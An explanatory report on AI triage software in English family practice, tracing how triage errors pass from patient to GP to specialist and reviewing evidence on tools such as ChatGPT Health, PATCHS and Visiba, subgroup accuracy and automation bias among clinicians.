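# AI triage from patient to family doctor to specialist: how errors travel, who catches them and who answers for them

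## The path from a patient's request to a specialist, and where AI enters it

AI triage is software that collects a patient's account of symptoms and recommends who should see the patient and how soon. Triage means sorting patients by urgency, which army surgeons were already doing on the battlefields of the Napoleonic wars. In a family doctor's practice, triage determines whether someone can manage at home, needs a routine appointment, needs a doctor today or should go straight to hospital, but it does not produce a diagnosis.

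The software's recommendation is seldom final. In England, as in many countries, a patient normally reaches a specialist through a family doctor, so several people handle one request. Each of them can correct an earlier mistake, miss it or add a new one. In this report, a link is any stage at which a person or system makes or changes a decision, and a review point is a link where a person could notice and correct an earlier error. England is a useful example of the whole chain because its National Health Service (NHS) is putting AI triage into a national app.

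### One request, link by link

Take an invented case. A man of 58 has felt a tightness across his chest on the stairs for two weeks. It goes away when he rests. He contacts his family doctor, whom the British call a general practitioner, or GP. His request then travels roughly like this:

| Link | Who decides | What they can see | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | The patient | His own symptoms and the questions on the form | Ticked answers, free text, sometimes a photo |
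| Sorting | Software, a receptionist, a pharmacist, a nurse or a doctor | The request, sometimes the patient's record | An urgency and a destination |
| The consultation | The GP or another clinician at the practice | The patient, the record, the request and its urgency label | Treatment, tests, advice or a decision to refer |
| The referral | The GP | Everything from the consultation | A letter or a question, with as much of the record as the GP attaches |
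| Sorting by the specialist service | A specialist or a member of the team | Mostly what the GP sent | A place on the waiting list, a request for tests, a redirection or advice |
| The reply | The GP, who has to act on it | The specialist's letter and the record | A plan for the patient |

Staff could catch an earlier mistake when they sort the request or check the software's sorting, the GP when seeing the patient, the specialist when reading the referral, and the GP again when reading the specialist's reply. A patient who comes back when things get worse is also a safeguard.

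The man can phone, walk in or fill in an online form. NHS England, the body that runs the health service, recommends in its guide for practices, *How to improve care navigation in general practice*, that all three routes feed a single process. Some forms are little more than a text box, while others take the patient through preset questions. The next person reads what he enters, so "a bit tight on the stairs, probably unfit" is likely to get a less urgent response than "chest pain". The words may not be his. *Choreographing Triage* (Brenman, Spitters and colleagues, 2026), based on about 600 hours of observation at three English practices, reports that receptionists at one of them filled in the form for patients who phoned or came to the desk.

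Who sorts the requests depends on the practice. At the sites in *Challenges to quality in contemporary, hybrid general practice*, it could be a receptionist, a back-office worker, a pharmacist, a nurse, a trainee or an established GP. Two of the practices that Brenman and colleagues studied had very different arrangements. An inner-city practice with about 16,000 patients sent every request to a triage doctor, who could face more than 300 in a day. At 300 requests, one doctor working ten hours would have two minutes for each. In a practice with 30,000 patients, receptionists sorted the requests and a GP triaged only the cases that looked particularly complex or uncertain. A receptionist there has to recognise that tightness on the stairs is one of those cases.

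The consultation provides more information than any other review point, because the GP can question the man, examine him and look through his record. But the GP can't correct a sorting error until the man arrives. If the sorting gave him a routine slot in a fortnight, the GP may see at once that his heart needs investigating, but two weeks late. If it sent him to a pharmacist or told him to rest, the GP may never hear of him.

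If the GP wants a heart specialist involved, there are two options. The GP can refer the man, which means asking the specialist to take over part of his care, or can ask for written advice while continuing to care for him. *Electronic patient record systems* (2026), from England's patient-safety investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), describes in detail what happens next. Both kinds of request usually travel through the NHS's electronic referral service. What the GP sends ranges from a short question in a free-text box to a document holding the patient's whole clinical record. The specialist has not met the patient, and specialists told HSSIB's investigators of obstacles to looking up more about patients in other systems. Unless someone goes back to the man, his assessment now rests on one text written from another.

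The specialist service can accept the referral, lower its urgency, ask for tests first, redirect it or return it to the GP with advice. NHS England told hospitals to set up a "single point of access" for each specialty by the start of October 2026, beginning with ten specialties. This is one digital entrance for both advice requests and planned referrals, though urgent referrals for suspected cancer stay outside it. Both kinds of request then join the same queue, and a clinician in the specialist team decides which patients get an appointment. NHS England says a GP who remains worried after receiving advice must still have a route to refer, but HSSIB found that local arrangements in some places had challenged that right.

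A consultant (a fully trained specialist) or a more junior doctor then replies by letter. Some GPs told HSSIB that they had assumed the reply was from a consultant. NHS England's target for answering requests for advice is five working days. In May 2026, most requests got a first response within two, while about 15% took more than ten.

### Three kinds of software

People use "AI triage" loosely. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from symptom checkers and clinical decision support. With a symptom checker, a member of the public types in symptoms at home and gets advice, often with no clinician involved. Clinical decision support gives professionals alerts, risk scores or guideline reminders inside the doctor's record system. AI triage takes in the patient's own report and assigns an urgency or a destination, with or without a clinician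 checking it.

These categories overlap, since a practice's online form may have a symptom checker built into it. In practice, the three differ in who acts on the output. The patient acts alone on a symptom checker's output, while a clinician using decision support considers the output alongside everything else they know about the patient. AI triage can work either way, which is why the phrase "with or without" in the definition matters so much for safety.

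The software also differs in how it works. A rule-based system follows a fixed tree of questions that its designers wrote, so the same answers always lead to the same result. A trained model estimates the probability that a new patient's problem is urgent, based on which combinations of answers went with urgent problems in past cases. A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, generates its next question or its summary by predicting likely text. It can therefore handle wording that nobody planned for, but its output is harder to foresee.

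The man on the stairs might answer no to a question about chest pain because he thinks of what he feels as tightness. A rule that depends on a yes would then not be triggered. Alamoudi and colleagues give the example of language-processing software that treats "feeling pressure in chest" as equivalent to angina, chest pain caused by reduced blood flow to the heart. That should help patients who do not use the textbook terms.

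AI also enters the path at other points. In *Primary care in the age of AI*, Painter and Schartau list tools that transcribe the consultation, write the referral letter and analyse photographs of skin lesions. A specialist may therefore read an AI-drafted letter about a consultation that began with an AI summary.

### Under-triage, over-triage and sensitivity

Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. Giving the man with chest tightness a routine appointment would be under-triage, and sending an ambulance for a common cold would be over-triage. Under-triage delays the patient's own care, while over-triage mostly harms other people by filling the urgent appointments they need.

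Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that the system rates as urgent:

sensitivity = urgent cases rated urgent ÷ all urgent cases

Alamoudi and colleagues give an invented example in which the software flags 180 of 200 white patients from the least deprived areas who need to be assessed the same day, a sensitivity of 90%. Among patients from ethnic minorities in the most deprived areas with the same need, it flags 55 of 80, or 69%. Across all four groups in the example, sensitivity is 83%, so a practice that looked only at the overall figure would not know that one group fared so much worse.

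Sensitivity also doesn't measure over-triage, so software that sent every patient to the emergency department would score 100%. Any claim about a triage tool's sensitivity therefore needs to include how many non-urgent patients the tool rated as urgent. Someone also has to decide which cases were truly urgent, whether by asking a panel of doctors or by checking who turned up in hospital within a day or two.

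### How far use has gone

The number of requests that could pass through such software has grown fast. Patients in England sent their GP practices about 2.7 million online requests in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025, according to Alamoudi and colleagues. A rule change explains some of the growth. Since 1 October 2025, every practice has had to keep its online form open for non-urgent requests throughout its working hours, according to NHS England's *Millions more online consultation submissions by patients to practices in September* (2025).

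Monthly online requests to GP practices have since exceeded their October 2025 level. They dipped to 7.8 million in December and then jumped to 9.2 million in January, according to *Online requests to GP practices rise steeply* (2026) in Pulse, a magazine for GPs. By July the total was 9.5 million, of which 6.1 million were about clinical matters and the rest mostly administrative, according to NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, July 2026* (2026). Practices still receive far more phone calls, which Pulse put at 31 million in October 2025.

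These figures count online forms, many of which contain no AI, so 9.5 million a month is not the number of AI assessments. The companies that supply the forms also supply the data, and several sent only part of it for July. One GP spokesperson told Pulse that better collection might account for some of the January rise.

The largest planned deployment is "My NHS GP", a tool inside the NHS App, the health service's smartphone app. The government announced it in 2025 as part of its ten-year health plan. The tool is for non-urgent problems, so patients do an early part of the triage themselves when they judge whether their problem is urgent before opening it. In March 2026 an NHS England director, Liz Clow, said that "a couple of GP practices" were piloting it with technology from outside companies, as reported in Pulse's *‘GP in your pocket’ AI function necessary to meet patient demand*.

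In July, NHS England published *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*. It plans for the tool to reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and every user of the app by April 2028. As of early December 2026, no newer timetable or fuller results had appeared in the news.

Accounts of the tool differ on whether a clinician reviews every request before the patient gets an answer. HTN, a health technology news site, reports in *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* that the patient answers questions that change with each reply and may add photos. The software writes a summary, a clinician reviews it, and the practice then phones or texts the patient with the next step. HTN also places the 200,000 patients in London. NHS England says the tool either directs patients to a service, such as a pharmacy or self-care advice, or gives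 clinicians the information they need to set priorities. On HTN's account, a clinician sees the chest tightness before the man gets an answer, but on NHS England's, he might be sent to a pharmacist without anyone at the practice having read his request. NHS England has given no figure for how many patients take each route.

It has published one headline result, from Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients, where the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29% while patient satisfaction held steady. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* points out that the announcement leaves out how many patients used the tool, whether they had merely moved from the phone to the app, and whether the practice's total workload fell. The announcement also gives no information on urgent cases that the tool rated too low.

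Without those numbers the 29% is hard to interpret. *Online Consultations in English General Practice*, an independent analysis of public data from about 6,000 practices, found that with digital triage the early-morning rush of phone calls eased, but total morning demand rose and patients were markedly less satisfied. The analysis covers digital triage in general, with or without AI, and such a comparison cannot prove cause. Still, a practice can have a shorter phone queue and more work, and a shorter queue does not show whether the triage is safe.

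Smart Triage, made by the company Rapid Health, already has a wider reach than My NHS GP will have next summer. It has run on practice websites since 2023, and in April 2026 it became available inside the NHS App to more than a million patients. More than 200 practices and groups of practices use it, according to Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App*. Patients book an appointment directly, whereas a request made through the app would previously have typically gone to the practice's inbox, as Health Tech World's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* (2026) explains, and patients offered a choice of slots now tend to pick one three to seven days ahead. Direct booking is convenient and surely fine for most problems, but it means that a request can become a booking without a member of staff first reading it in the inbox. If the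 software has under-triaged a patient, the next review point may be the appointment itself, several days later.

Deployments elsewhere are mostly smaller or narrower. Alamoudi and colleagues report that in Iceland, a trained model for respiratory symptoms improved how patients were sorted by risk before they visited community clinics. In Brazil, triage between the family doctor and the specialist made referrals more appropriate. Studies in Sweden and Italy found that work became easier to follow, though patients and staff continued to doubt whether to trust the tools.

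## How accurate the first automated assessment is

The software that first assesses the patient takes in their account, asks about some of what the account leaves out, and turns the answers into an urgency level. If it makes a mistake at any of these steps, the practice receives an urgency level that looks exactly like a correct one.

### From symptoms to an urgency level

Patients describe their problem in free text, by answering preset questions, or both. PATCHS, an online form that about a fifth of English practices were using in early 2024, relies on free text. Its chatbot asks open questions about the problem and about the patient's ideas, worries and expectations (*Patient experiences of an online consultation system*). The questions vary with the type of request but not with the answers, so the man with tightness on the stairs would get the same next question whether or not he had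 mentioned that the tightness goes away when he rests.

Visiba Triage uses structured questions instead. At one NHS partnership, patients got a link by text message or a receptionist went through the questions with them by phone, according to Visiba's *AI enabled triage at the front door of primary care*. The receptionist then saw a recommended urgency on an eight-level scale, adapted from one used in emergency departments. Slides on the tool from BCS, the British professional body for computing, describe it as rule-based, with no machine learning, so it is "AI" only in a loose sense.

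The automated triage behind NHS 111, the health service's national advice line, can ask follow-up questions, but only those in its fixed question tree. When such systems have little information, they may rate patients as more urgent as a precaution, according to Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*. A large language model can ask about anything, but it can also give advice without asking any questions.

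The last step differs most between the three kinds of software. In a rule-based tool, the rules set the urgency level. A trained model estimates a probability, so its developers must choose a cut-off above which a request counts as urgent. If they lower the cut-off, the software misses fewer urgent patients but puts more routine ones into the urgent queue. A language model usually has no explicit cut-off. It writes a recommendation, and its developers' instructions affect how cautious that recommendation is.

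The assessment of the man on the stairs could go wrong at any of these points. He might leave out his father's heart attack at 55 because no question prompts him to mention it. He might play down the tightness, or describe it with a word that doesn't trigger the rule about pain. Even if a model scores him as a moderate risk, which would be about right, a cut-off set too high would still classify him as routine.

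### The ChatGPT Health test and its critics

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 960 of its responses, collected by 11 January. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. They ran each of the 60 versions 16 times, once for each combination of the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's sex, whether there was an obstacle to getting care, and whether someone else remarked on how serious the problem was. Three doctors set the right answers on a four-level scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

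For half the vignettes, the doctors accepted only one triage level. On those, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends. It was right in 93% of responses where the patient needed to see a doctor within weeks, but in only 48% of responses to emergencies. In the other 52% (33 of 64), it under-triaged the patient by recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home, mostly by recommending a scheduled appointment.

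The 52% comes from 64 responses to only four vignettes, which covered two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the tool on four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery) and found no under-triage in 128 responses. The tool seems weakest when the patient is still coping but could become dangerously ill within hours. The test doesn't show that the tool misses half of all emergencies.

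Other people's remarks also had a narrower effect than the headline result suggests. In borderline cases, where the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" raised the share of shifted responses from 3% to 13%. Some of the remarks were false alarms, and only slightly more than half of the shifts were towards less urgent care. Nearly all the shifted answers stayed within the range the doctors accepted. In clear-cut cases the remarks made no significant difference. A man with two weeks of tightness on exertion is arguably borderline, though, so "my wife says I'm out of shape" could affect his assessment.

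Researchers gave ChatGPT Health the case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. It showed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 runs without test results. When the researchers added normal blood results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide, the banner did not appear in any run.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". Medical Economics reported the company's argument that the tool works through a conversation in which patients answer follow-up questions, whereas in the test it had to give a verdict from a single message.

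Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. The original prompt required the model to answer with one of four letters and forbade clarifying questions. They gave the 60 vignettes, without the added remarks and obstacles, to six later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer.

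| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage in the four emergency vignettes | Answers within the accepted range, all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 17% | 82% |
| Original, without the answer instructions | Prose | 35% | 81% |
| Patient's style | Prose | 50% | 79% |
| Patient's style | One letter | 21% | 84% |

The right-hand column barely changes, while the emergency rate triples. Much of the difference comes from how prose answers were scored. For ketoacidosis without blood results, the typical answer was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. Two language models acting as judges graded only the main recommendation, so this counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor on the team, who did not know the judges' verdicts, rated 20 of 23 sampled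 answers as safe. The doctor also disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department, although Ramaswamy and colleagues had written that no experienced clinician would delay such cases.

The retest greatly weakens the evidence for the 52% figure, but the models still mostly fell short of the benchmark's answer on the asthma case without measurements, whatever the format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. They also tested the underlying models rather than ChatGPT Health itself, and companies have since released newer models. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, from the hospital group behind the original test, lists children's care and use in languages other than English among the areas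 for further work. Neither the 52% nor the 17% is a usable estimate of how often a current chatbot under-triages emergencies.

A model's wrong answers would be less dangerous if it reported low confidence in them, because staff could check those answers more closely. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to state its confidence along with its rating. The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time. They reported high confidence in 96% of all available ratings, so high confidence hardly distinguished good answers from bad.

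### What changes when a patient does the typing

OpenAI assumes in its defence that a conversation improves the assessment. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had already tested such conversations with 1,298 British adults. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each participant read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

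When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 45%. They were no better than the group without a chatbot at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming relevant conditions.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the person's first message gave only partial information. In seven of those the person added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but in the other nine the model had only that partial information. In the other direction, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, yet most participants' final answers didn't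 include one. A typical conversation produced two possible conditions. Only a third of the conditions suggested were correct, and people were not good at telling which to take seriously.

Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

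A doctor who writes a test case does much of the triage by deciding which facts to include, so a score from such a test overstates how well the software performs when a patient supplies the facts. The size of the loss in practice depends on who acts on the output. If the software sorts requests for a practice's staff, the patient doesn't have to interpret its advice, but any facts the patient left out are still missing. If it advises the patient directly, both problems apply. The conditional advice in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' retest, such as going to hospital if the ketones are high, leaves the final step of triage to the patient.

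Developers would like to replace human testers with simulated patients, which are cheap and available in any number. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients chose the right level 57% of the time, more often than the real participants did, but their results in a given scenario only weakly predicted how people would do in it. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), which sets out a way to evaluate emergency triage tools, likewise treats automated scoring as a screening step that needs checking against human clinical judgement. It also separates the accuracy of the urgency level from whether the tool asked enough questions, a distinction that is lost in a single accuracy figure.

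Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are old. According to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), OpenAI argues that it has since corrected some of the problems. That is plausible, since 37% of prose answers in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' retest included at least one direct question to the patient. But testing whether newer models get the missing facts out of real people would take another experiment of the same kind, preferably with people who are actually ill, because Bean's participants were reading about somebody else's symptoms, without the fear or pain.

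### Two tools in English practices

The tools that English practices use have had less public scrutiny than ChatGPT, although their output can decide which patient a doctor sees first.

*Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence vs General Practitioners Decision-Making in Same-Day Appointments Triage* compares Visiba Triage with GPs' own urgency ratings for 649 patients who asked for a same-day appointment in the first half of 2024. Software and GP chose the same one of eight levels in 83.7% of cases. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for:

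kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.69, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 47% of cases. If the requests had been spread evenly over eight levels, chance agreement would have been about 12%, so most requests must have fallen into one or two levels. The 83.7% agreement is therefore mainly evidence about common requests of middling urgency, and much weaker evidence about the rare urgent ones.

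When the software and the GPs disagreed, the software usually gave the higher urgency, and GPs judged none of the cases it had rated non-urgent to be emergencies. This is only partly reassuring, because zero events in 649 cases is compatible with a true rate of about one in 200. The uncertainty is even greater because only some of the 649 were rated non-urgent. The comparison also used a GP's opinion of the urgency as its standard, so it can't detect cases where the GP and the software made the same mistake.

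The fullest account of PATCHS is a trial protocol, *Evaluating the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Online Consultations* (Brown, Peek and Kontopantelis, 2024). Spectra Analytics, the company behind the form, used about 44,000 past requests from 52 practices to train an optional AI add-on. The model learned to use the patient's text, the type of request and demographic details to predict whether staff had marked the request as urgent or as an emergency. "Urgent" meant that the patient could come to harm if the request was not resolved within 48 hours, and "emergency" meant within 24 hours. Staff and patients in design workshops wanted the model to miss as few urgent and emergency requests as possible, so the developers tuned it for sensitivity.

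The model's sensitivity was 84% on requests that the developers had held back from training. In a later evaluation of nearly 20,000 new requests at 14 practices, sensitivity was 94%. Because the model learned from what patients type, it can interpret misspelled words, and it correctly flagged "struglin for breth".

Brown and colleagues also report that staff marked 6.5% of requests as urgent or emergency. Out of 1,000 requests, that is about 65, of which the software would miss about 10 at 84% sensitivity or 4 at 94%. The protocol does not report how often the software wrongly flags routine requests. If we assume, purely for illustration, that it flags one in ten of the 935 routine requests, staff would see about 94 false alarms alongside about 60 correct flags, so more than half of all flags would be false.

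The staff's labels are another weak point. If receptionists regularly underrate a certain kind of request, the model learns to underrate it too, and the shared mistake counts as a success in the evaluation. If staff could see the software's flag before choosing their own label, agreement would rise for that reason alone.

After a "routine" rating, PATCHS may show the patient self-help advice, and the patient can then cancel the request. The cancelled request goes into a separate folder, which staff can check if they wish, and never enters the normal inbox. The man on the stairs could read a page about getting fitter and cancel his request without anyone at the practice seeing it.

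Brown and colleagues designed a controlled trial to test whether the add-on helps. It randomly assigned at least 20 practices to get the AI straight away and at least 20 to get it a year later. The main outcome is the share of urgent and emergency requests that staff fail to complete within 48 and 24 hours respectively, which was about 25% before the trial. The researchers also planned to count emergency department visits and emergency admissions. ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024), an entry in a public register of trials, gives April 2026 as the completion date. The current entry describes the study as completed but has no results.

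When results come, the main outcome, the share of urgent requests handled late, will need careful reading because the two groups of practices count urgent requests differently. In practices with the AI, a request counts as urgent if staff label it so, or if the software does and staff leave the label alone. In the other practices, only a staff label counts. If the software flags many routine requests, and these go to the top of the inbox and get a quick reply, the share of "urgent" requests handled late would fall even if patients with truly urgent problems waited as long as before. Emergency admissions are harder to distort this way.

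The lead investigator, Benjamin Brown, is also part-time chief medical officer of Spectra Analytics and owns shares in it. The protocol declares this and assigns the analysis to the university team, with an independent steering committee.

### Why accuracy figures vary so much

Symptom checkers have a longer record than either of those tools. Shaw and colleagues report that their accuracy ranges from about 48% to 90%. This range reflects both real differences in accuracy and differences in what researchers counted as correct.

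How accurate a symptom checker appears depends heavily on which measure is used. *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment* compares the advice of Omaolo, a Finnish symptom checker, with a nurse's in 877 real cases. The two matched exactly in 54% of cases and sensitivity was 63%, yet the paper classes 97.6% of the assessments as safe. There were 22 under-triaged assessments for every 100 suitable ones, or about 15% of the total, so most of the under-triaged cases must have counted as safe.

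The tools also change quickly. In *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, which used the details of 37 emergency patients, ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe advice in 41% of cases, ChatGPT 4 in 22%, and Ada, a dedicated symptom checker, in 14%. By late 2025, language models could do better than dedicated software. Hannah Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and NHS 111 online on ten invented cases. Both language models recognised all five emergencies, while NHS 111 under-triaged one. Five emergencies are far too few to rank the three, but older rule-based software clearly can't be assumed to be safe.

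The experts who set the standard do not always agree. *Real-World Performance of a New Online Eye Symptom Triage Tool (Eye+Dot)* reports on 282 patients at an emergency eye clinic. The tool rated 1.4% of them as less urgent than the eye specialists did and 36.5% as more urgent. Triage nurses did worse, at 3.2% and 59.6%. But the two specialists barely agreed with each other (kappa 0.22), so a good part of the tool's apparent error may be disagreement among doctors.

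### The missing studies from family practice

Alamoudi and colleagues draw on a review of 22 studies of AI-supported triage. Nineteen used real patient data from emergency departments or hospitals. The other three were about primary care, which includes family doctors, and relied on invented cases or interviews instead.

The zero refers only to those 22 studies. There is some evidence from real patients elsewhere, including the Visiba comparison and the PATCHS figures. *Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage* compared a Canadian tool's advice with the treating doctor's plan for 300 patients in primary care clinics. But these studies mostly measure whether software agrees with a professional, and they don't follow patients to find out who came to harm.

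Results from emergency departments transfer poorly to a GP practice. Alamoudi and colleagues note that the "area under the curve" in controlled evaluations is typically between 0.82 and 0.94. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen urgent patient a higher score than a randomly chosen non-urgent one. It measures only how well the model ranks patients, and the number of urgent cases the software misses depends on the cut-off score. Emergency patients have also decided that something is wrong, and a nurse can take their pulse and blood pressure. The GP practice often has only a few typed lines from someone who may not think the problem is serious, and urgent cases are much rarer among GP patients.

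Shaw and colleagues reached a similar view of the evidence in July 2026, when they published the plan for an NHS evaluation of AI triage. They expect to finish the evaluation by the end of January 2027. It will study how practices use the tools and propose ways to monitor them, so it is unlikely to produce an error rate for each product.

### Accuracy for different groups of patients

Few studies report accuracy by age, ethnicity, language or deprivation, and Alamoudi and colleagues found almost none that combine two of these, such as age and ethnicity. Reviews from several countries do report that software and clinicians disagree more often about patients with several long-term illnesses and about people who aren't using their native language.

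A model may assess some patients less accurately because it learns from people who have used the form, and in Britain those who use internet consultations tend to be younger, richer and better educated. If an older patient or a recent immigrant describes breathlessness in a way that seldom occurs in the training data, the model has fewer similar examples to draw on. A rule-based tool can fail the same patients if they misunderstand a question.

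In the ChatGPT Health test, under-triage was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from an 8-point advantage for Black patients to a 14-point disadvantage. The test also changed only the description of the patient, not the clinical account, so it could detect a model that treats the word "Black" differently but not one that performs badly on the way particular groups describe their symptoms. All the vignettes were in fluent English.

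Studies of real patients have told us little more. The Visiba study found that people aged 60 and over were much less likely to be satisfied (their adjusted odds were a quarter of those in the comparison group), but this doesn't show whether their assessments were less accurate. Most of its participants were white women. In the larger PATCHS evaluation, 21% of patients were non-white, but the protocol reports a single sensitivity for all patients. The Omaolo study collected no data on age or gender, so nobody can check whether accuracy varied with either.

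Alamoudi and colleagues suggest that a gap of more than five percentage points in sensitivity between groups should trigger a review of the software. The rule is sensible but needs a lot of data. Measuring one group's sensitivity to within five points takes about 140 urgent cases when the true value is near 90%. If 6.5% of requests are urgent, as in PATCHS, that means more than 2,000 requests from that group. For a group that sends 2% of all requests, the total is more than 100,000. No single practice could collect that many in a useful time, but a supplier with hundreds of practices could. A follow-on PATCHS study is large enough, with an estimated 226,821 patients according to Veeva's copy of its trial record, *Improving the accuracy of artificial intelligence triage in primary care*.

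## What the family doctor's review catches and misses

Before a specialist is involved, a practice usually has two chances to correct a wrong rating. Someone may notice it while sorting the requests, or the GP may notice it when seeing the patient. The catch rate measures how well a review point does this:

catch rate = wrong assessments corrected there ÷ wrong assessments that reach it

The practice's catch rate excludes patients who never reach the review point. If the man who feels tightness on the stairs reads a self-help page and cancels his request, the rate stays the same because nobody had a chance to catch the error.

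Measuring how often review catches the software's errors in an ordinary practice would require knowing the right answer for every request, including those on which software and staff agreed. *Designing for situated AI-human decision making* (Wilson, Scott and colleagues, 2024) evaluated AI sorting of requests in British practices without such a set of answers. The usable numbers come from experiments in which researchers planted the errors.

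### Who looks, at what, and for how long

In the system Wilson and colleagues studied, the patient picks one of about 100 questionnaires. Fixed rules then suggest a team, a type of contact (such as a phone call or a face-to-face appointment) and an urgency. Staff can approve all three with one click but must choose a new value for each one they want to change, so agreeing is always quicker.

The person clicking varied by practice. In practices with many online requests, a team of doctors took turns sorting them and at other times saw patients their colleagues had sorted. Other practices used clinically trained staff who weren't doctors, or administrators with clinical support. Doctors on a rota see what happens when the sorting is wrong, but an administrator may never hear of it. Administrators are also less able to check the software's suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*,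 a 2026 review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and juniors agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

The review also depends on what the reviewer can see. *Healthcare leaders’ experiences of implementing artificial intelligence for medical history-taking and triage* describes an AI triage tool in four Swedish regions that gave staff a report with the patient's symptoms, an urgency rating and a list of possible diagnoses. In *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care*, Larsson, Siira and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 professionals who used the tool. These professionals often only glanced at the report, and those who read it looked mainly at the patient's own free text, which the company had added on the recommendation of staff.

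That addition was important because nobody can check a summary without seeing the original. A summary such as "58, male, short of fitness, routine" looks reasonable to a reader who doesn't know that the man wrote "tight".

The Swedish staff had a standard 15 minutes for triage, and found it too short when the patient had left things out. One nurse said a history could take 20 minutes or more if there was a language barrier. The English triage doctor has two minutes per request, which is enough to read a short request and perhaps glance at the record, but not to ring the patient.

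Whether anyone looks at cases rated routine depends on the product. The staff Wilson and colleagues observed saw the suggestions and had to approve or change them. With tools that let patients book directly, a routine request can become an appointment without anyone reviewing it. PATCHS puts cancelled requests in a folder that staff may or may not open.

Patients can't easily tell which of these is happening. For *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage* (2025), Steerling, Svedberg and colleagues interviewed 12 patients and 14 professionals in Sweden. Many of the patients saw no need to question the software's output because they trusted the health service around it. When the doctor asked one patient every question again, the patient concluded that the answers hadn't been passed on. Another raised a worse possibility, that a patient who is confident the doctor has read the form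 won't repeat what it contained, and if the doctor hasn't read it, neither will notice the gap.

HSSIB found a case in which review failed twice. According to LBC's *Accessing GP services online could pose risk to patient safety, probe finds*, a patient's online request mentioned a history of skin cancer. Administrative staff triaged the request, and the GP made a non-urgent referral to dermatology after a phone consultation. The symptoms got worse while the patient waited. The patient then sent a second request, which didn't mention that relatives had had skin cancer, and the administrators who handled it thought follow-up was already in place. A GP suspected a more aggressive cancer only at an appointment two weeks later, and referred the patient urgently.

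The investigation covered online forms in general, with or without AI. It found that the forms did not always let practices collect the information they needed (HSSIB, *Patient and staff concerns over GP online consultation tools*, 2024) and that practices under-reported harm (Digital Health, *Patient harm linked to GP tech is ‘underreported’, says report*). A practice with no incident reports may therefore have caught its errors or failed to recognise them.

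### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Aviation researchers described it first, and medical researchers later found it in doctors who used decision support.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, takes its clearest estimate of how wrong AI suggestions affect doctors from a 2023 hospital experiment. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside what the radiologists believed were suggestions from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

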